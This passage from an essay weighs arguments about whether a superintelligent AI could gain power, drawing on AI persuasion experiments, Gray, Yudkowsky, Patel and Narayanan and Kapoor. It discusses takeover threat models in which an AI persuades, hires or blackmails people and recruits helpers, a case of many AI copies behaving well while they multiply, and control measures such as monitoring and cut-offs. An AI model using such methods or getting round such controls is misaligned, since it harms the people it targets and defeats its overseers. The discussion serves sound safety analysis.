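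*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The 14,779 participants were again UK adults. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral conversation. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, unlike Cegłowski's cat, which doesn't want to get into the carrier.

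In the last of the experiments comparing AI with human experts, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later the researchers gave people another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it people donated.

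Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donors were giving away part of a small bonus. Nobody tried to get participants to hand over their savings or break their employer's security rules. The participants had also agreed to a conversation and were paid for it, whereas someone outside a study who doesn't want to listen can close the window. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, note that the effects outside a study may depend on whether people are willing to put as much effort into talking about politics as the participants did.

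Some evidence suggests that firmer commitments are harder to shift. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Suspicion also helps people resist. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less effective at talking people out of misconceptions about economics if they thought it was politically biased. Someone who knew that an AI was trying to take control would have a much better reason to be suspicious.

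Gray lists three methods, which are persuasion, hiring and blackmail. Hiring and blackmail can work on people who remain unconvinced, because they change what a person gains or loses by refusing, much as treats do for a cat. The persuasion experiments tested neither, since the AI had nothing to pay or threaten people with. Hiring requires money and blackmail requires a damaging secret, so an AI that started with neither would still have to begin by talking to people.

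An AI might not have to win over anyone determined to refuse, however. The owner in Cegłowski's example needs one particular cat in the carrier, whereas an AI looking for a helper could try many people. If only one person in a hundred would agree to its request, and it approached 500 people whose answers were independent, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or more than 99%. But if one person in a hundred would report the request to somebody able to stop the AI, the chance of at least one report is also more than 99%.

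## Individual intelligence, organised groups and power

An AI that recruits helpers would be doing what presidents and chief executives do, since they get little done alone. Cegłowski's two cat stories each set one clever mind against one stubborn animal, so they leave out how humans came to dominate animals. If human power comes from our brains, a better brain should worry us, but if it comes from tools, institutions and knowledge that no single brain could have produced, a lone superintelligence might be less formidable than it sounds.

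### The squishy things

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence* that humans owe their power to their brains. Five million years ago, he writes, predators had teeth and claws, their prey had shells, horns and poison, and no species had a decisive weapon. Our ancestors, whom he calls "the Squishy Things", then appeared with no armour, claws or venom. Their fingers were too weak to break a tree, and their bodies couldn't get hot enough to melt metal. Anyone watching would have thought it absurd that they might one day make steel, let alone manipulate DNA. He thinks it is just as short-sighted to say that an AI can't do anything interesting over the internet until somebody builds it a robot body.

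Yudkowsky also argues against a narrow picture of intelligence. People hear the word and think of a socially inept chess grandmaster, so they object that success also takes charisma, or that intelligence is no match for a gun. He replies that charisma comes from the brain and that people used their intelligence to invent guns. They also invented money, which works because people go on believing in it.

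Yudkowsky is right about charisma, at least when it consists of predicting how people will react and finding the right thing to say. But a gun is usually the product of other people's intelligence. Major Meredith's gunners, for example, hadn't invented the machine gun, and someone who isn't intelligent can still use a gun to shoot an unarmed genius. Yudkowsky also understates how much fingers matter. They can grip a stone and tie a knot, and without them a dolphin with a human brain would have had great trouble smelting iron.

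The timing is also a problem for his argument. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so people with brains much like ours spent most of their history without metal, money or guns.

### Tools that nobody could make alone

Cegłowski's last inside argument is about *Gilligan's Island*, a 1960s American sitcom about castaways. One of them, the Professor, is supposed to be among the greatest minds of his time. He makes a radio out of coconuts, but the castaways never manage to build a boat. In the Idle Words text, Cegłowski adds a more serious example, saying that if you stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make microchips again. He thinks intelligence is spread across a whole civilisation, and that people who fear AI wrongly treat it as belonging to individual minds.

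On the island, the chip designers would lack other people's knowledge, such as how to purify silicon or grind a lens. They would also lack factories, power stations and suppliers, which are means rather than intelligence. An AI that had learned from much of what people have written might have a lot of that knowledge, but it would still lack the factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor build a general account of AI on a similar idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think that ranking species on a single scale of intelligence is a mistake, and that AI's effects will depend on its power. Humans today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but, unlike them, can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to knowledge and tools. In a sense, they say, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared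 with people who had no technology.

This comparison keeps the brain the same and changes the tools, so it can only show the effect of tools. Yudkowsky concludes that brains matter by comparing humans with lions and wolves, whose brains are very different from ours. The two conclusions can both be right. Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans and the same raw materials, but they have developed only simple tools. It seems that a species needs certain mental abilities before it can accumulate technology, and that most of its power then comes from that technology.

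Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. They divide the danger into two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. In their view, people who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step, and so concentrate on aligning a very powerful AI's goals with ours. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from leading to power. A company can give an AI only the access it needs for its task, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible, and install cut-offs that stop it automatically when something goes wrong.

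They also expect ordinary caution to help, because an AI will have to prove itself in unimportant jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important.

Like Kraus, Narayanan and Kapoor expect an AI's rivals to have AI as well. They see no useful sense in which an AI would be more intelligent than people using AI. Chess is an exception, because speed matters so much that a human partner can hardly do better than play the engine's recommended moves, but they think few real tasks are like chess. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The Save the Children experiment doesn't refute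 this prediction. They had already discounted a similar test with £20 at stake, on the grounds that people often give to charity anyway.

### Authority and trust

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that power comes mainly from other people's cooperation. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that he had defined intelligence as power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people clearly don't have the most of it. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes, and he suspects that extreme power may be more closely correlated with height than with such skill.

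Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled us, because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because the US government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate. He would lose most of his power if they stopped, however clever he was.

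Patel thinks intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income but strongly with how well a country does. Patel thinks this is because people in smarter societies save more and cooperate better, so everyone benefits from everyone else's intelligence. The national figures are hard to interpret, because rich countries can afford better food and schools, which raise test scores. His historical example is easier to accept. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, who helped it build a global empire.

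Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, and thinks this is a better picture of the future than a single AI outthinking everybody. He doesn't deny that an AI could seek power, or that it could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he argues that companies are now training AI to do valuable jobs such as coding, and that being good at those jobs has little to do with being powerful.

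This picture is more plausible than a single brilliant AI acting alone, but it isn't obviously safer. A successful automated firm would have money, suppliers, customers and legal contracts, and the AIs running it wouldn't need to trick anybody to get them.

### Are powerful people more intelligent?

Patel's remark about physicists is an impression, and Yudkowsky has reported nearly the opposite one. He once attended a gathering where about half the guests were chief executives, mostly of technology companies. He found the executives quicker than most people to understand difficult subjects, readier to take up other people's suggestions, and apparently happier, though he had grown up thinking that such people rose through charm and flattery.

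This is weak evidence, as Yudkowsky partly admits. He met only powerful people who go to the kind of events he gets invited to. He also judged them by their conversation, and people often reach the top of an organisation partly because they come across well. The few members of Congress he had met impressed him less than the hedge fund managers did, though only the members of Congress could make laws.

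Sweden has much better data, because for decades its armed forces tested the cognitive ability of nearly every young man at about 18, before his career could influence the result. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the scores of more than a million men with the jobs they later held. The median chief executive of a large company had scored better than about 83% of men, which means about one man in six did at least as well. The study also looked at height and at a psychologist's rating of traits such as emotional stability. For every large-company chief executive, there were more than a hundred managers who had a better combination of all three measures than the typical large-company chief executive but never got such a job.

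*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used the same kind of test for 59,000 Swedish men. Better-paid men had higher scores on average, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, which roughly one man in six reaches. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

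These results fit Patel's view better than Yudkowsky's impression. Intelligence seems to help people get fairly near the top, with other factors determining who reaches it. But the plateau doesn't show that extra intelligence stops being useful. Luck and family connections could lift enough men with ordinary scores into the top 1% to hold down its average score, even if every extra point on the test still improved a man's chances of getting there. Pay is also not the same as power, although it buys many of the means of gaining power.

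Differences among people may also be a poor guide to superintelligence for a statistical reason. Yudkowsky has argued that the range from the village idiot to Einstein is a tiny part of the range from an amoeba to a human. If so, people are so alike in intelligence that other differences between them will usually affect their power more.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that ability and power have a correlation of 0.8 across a very wide range of minds, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. Now take a group whose members have only one fifth of that spread in ability. The correlation within the group is

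r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation across the wide range and u is the group's spread in ability as a fraction of the wider spread. With r = 0.8 and u = 0.2, this gives 0.16 / √0.3856, or about 0.26.

The correlation falls because ability varies less in the narrow group, while everything else varies as much as before. Across the wide range, ability accounts for 64% of the variation in power (0.8²), and things like wealth and luck account for the other 36%. In the narrow group, the part due to ability shrinks to a twenty-fifth, from 0.64 to 0.0256, while the rest stays at 0.36, so ability accounts for only about 7% of the group's variation in power.

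So a weak link between intelligence and power among people is compatible with a strong one across a wider range of minds. But it isn't evidence for a strong one, since the link would also look weak among people if it were weak everywhere. The formula assumes the same straight line, with the same scatter around it, at every level of intelligence, and the Swedish earnings suggest that the pattern may not be so simple even among humans. Nobody has data from above the human range, where power might level off as intelligence increases, or might rise faster.

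### A village of Einsteins

Gray replies in his MIRI article that the Gilligan's Island argument supports the opposite conclusion. If civilisations are powerful because they combine many minds, then computers should do very well, because they can combine minds faster and more smoothly than we can. He suggests imagining "an Einstein per blade" (a blade is a thin server that slots into a rack) rather than one colossal Einstein. A single rack could then hold several villages of Einsteins. The AI could add more just by copying its code onto new hardware, with no hiring or training. The Einsteins would all start with humanity's accumulated knowledge, and whatever one learned, the others could quickly learn too.

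Karnofsky's argument about an army of copies relies on the same idea, as does a reader's reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader argues that because people have different abilities, human groups have to combine those abilities, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct everyone else. An AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people, and thousands of nearly identical copies of it could pursue the same goals.

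This is a good answer to the objection that an AI would be a lone mind, but copying supplies only some of what a civilisation has. Even the knowledge would have gaps because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, much of what an organisation knows is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. Einsteins who had read everything published about chipmaking would still have to learn a lot from Intel's staff or by trial and error. Trevithick's contemporaries could also notice his mistakes, but the Einsteins might all make the same ones.

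Adding copies doesn't add factories, and each new copy needs more hardware to run on. The Einsteins are worse off in this respect than the castaways, who could at least live on coconuts, but unlike the castaways they can trade with the rest of the world.

Authority is even harder to copy. If somebody made a thousand copies of the American president, there would still be only one presidency, and the copies would have to argue over which of them the public and the courts should recognise. Trust is easier to copy, because people trust those with a good record, and one copy's record is some evidence about the others. A company that is happy with one AI bookkeeper can take on a thousand copies without checking references for each, whereas human bookkeepers would each have to earn a reputation. But one copy caught stealing would cast suspicion on all of them.

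Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is about how soon people will trust AI with important decisions. Alexander also dismisses Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about ranking minds. He writes that it may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but that Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew.

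Alexander also thinks they have looked at the wrong users to judge how cautiously AI will be adopted. They point out that institutions such as hospitals and courts have been slow to adopt modern AI for predicting things like sepsis or reoffending. He replies that doctors simply started using ChatGPT, and cites a study in which 76% of them had used it for clinical decisions. He expects the boldest users, above all AI companies, governments and armed forces, to set the pace of adoption. In one survey he cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

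These figures show that people are quick to ask AI for advice. That does not yet give AI authority, since a doctor, for example, still has to sign the prescription. But an adviser everybody follows has a good deal of power, and people who connect an agent to their email and payment accounts have gone beyond asking for advice.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that Alexander mostly talks past them. They say that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This is clearly true of a missing factory or an election, but less clearly true of somebody's decision, because a better-designed AI might be better at changing that person's mind. Alexander expects a superintelligence to influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape.

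The rule that an AI must first prove itself in small jobs has a similar weakness. It would catch the robot that steals paperclips, but not AIs like Karnofsky's, which mostly behave well while their numbers grow. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an engineering problem, and note that the people checking an AI can examine its inner workings. Alexander agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would work against something much more capable. He compares them to the precautions that protect ordinary people from hackers, which the CIA no doubt takes too, though it still has to worry about whether its own employees are Russian spies.
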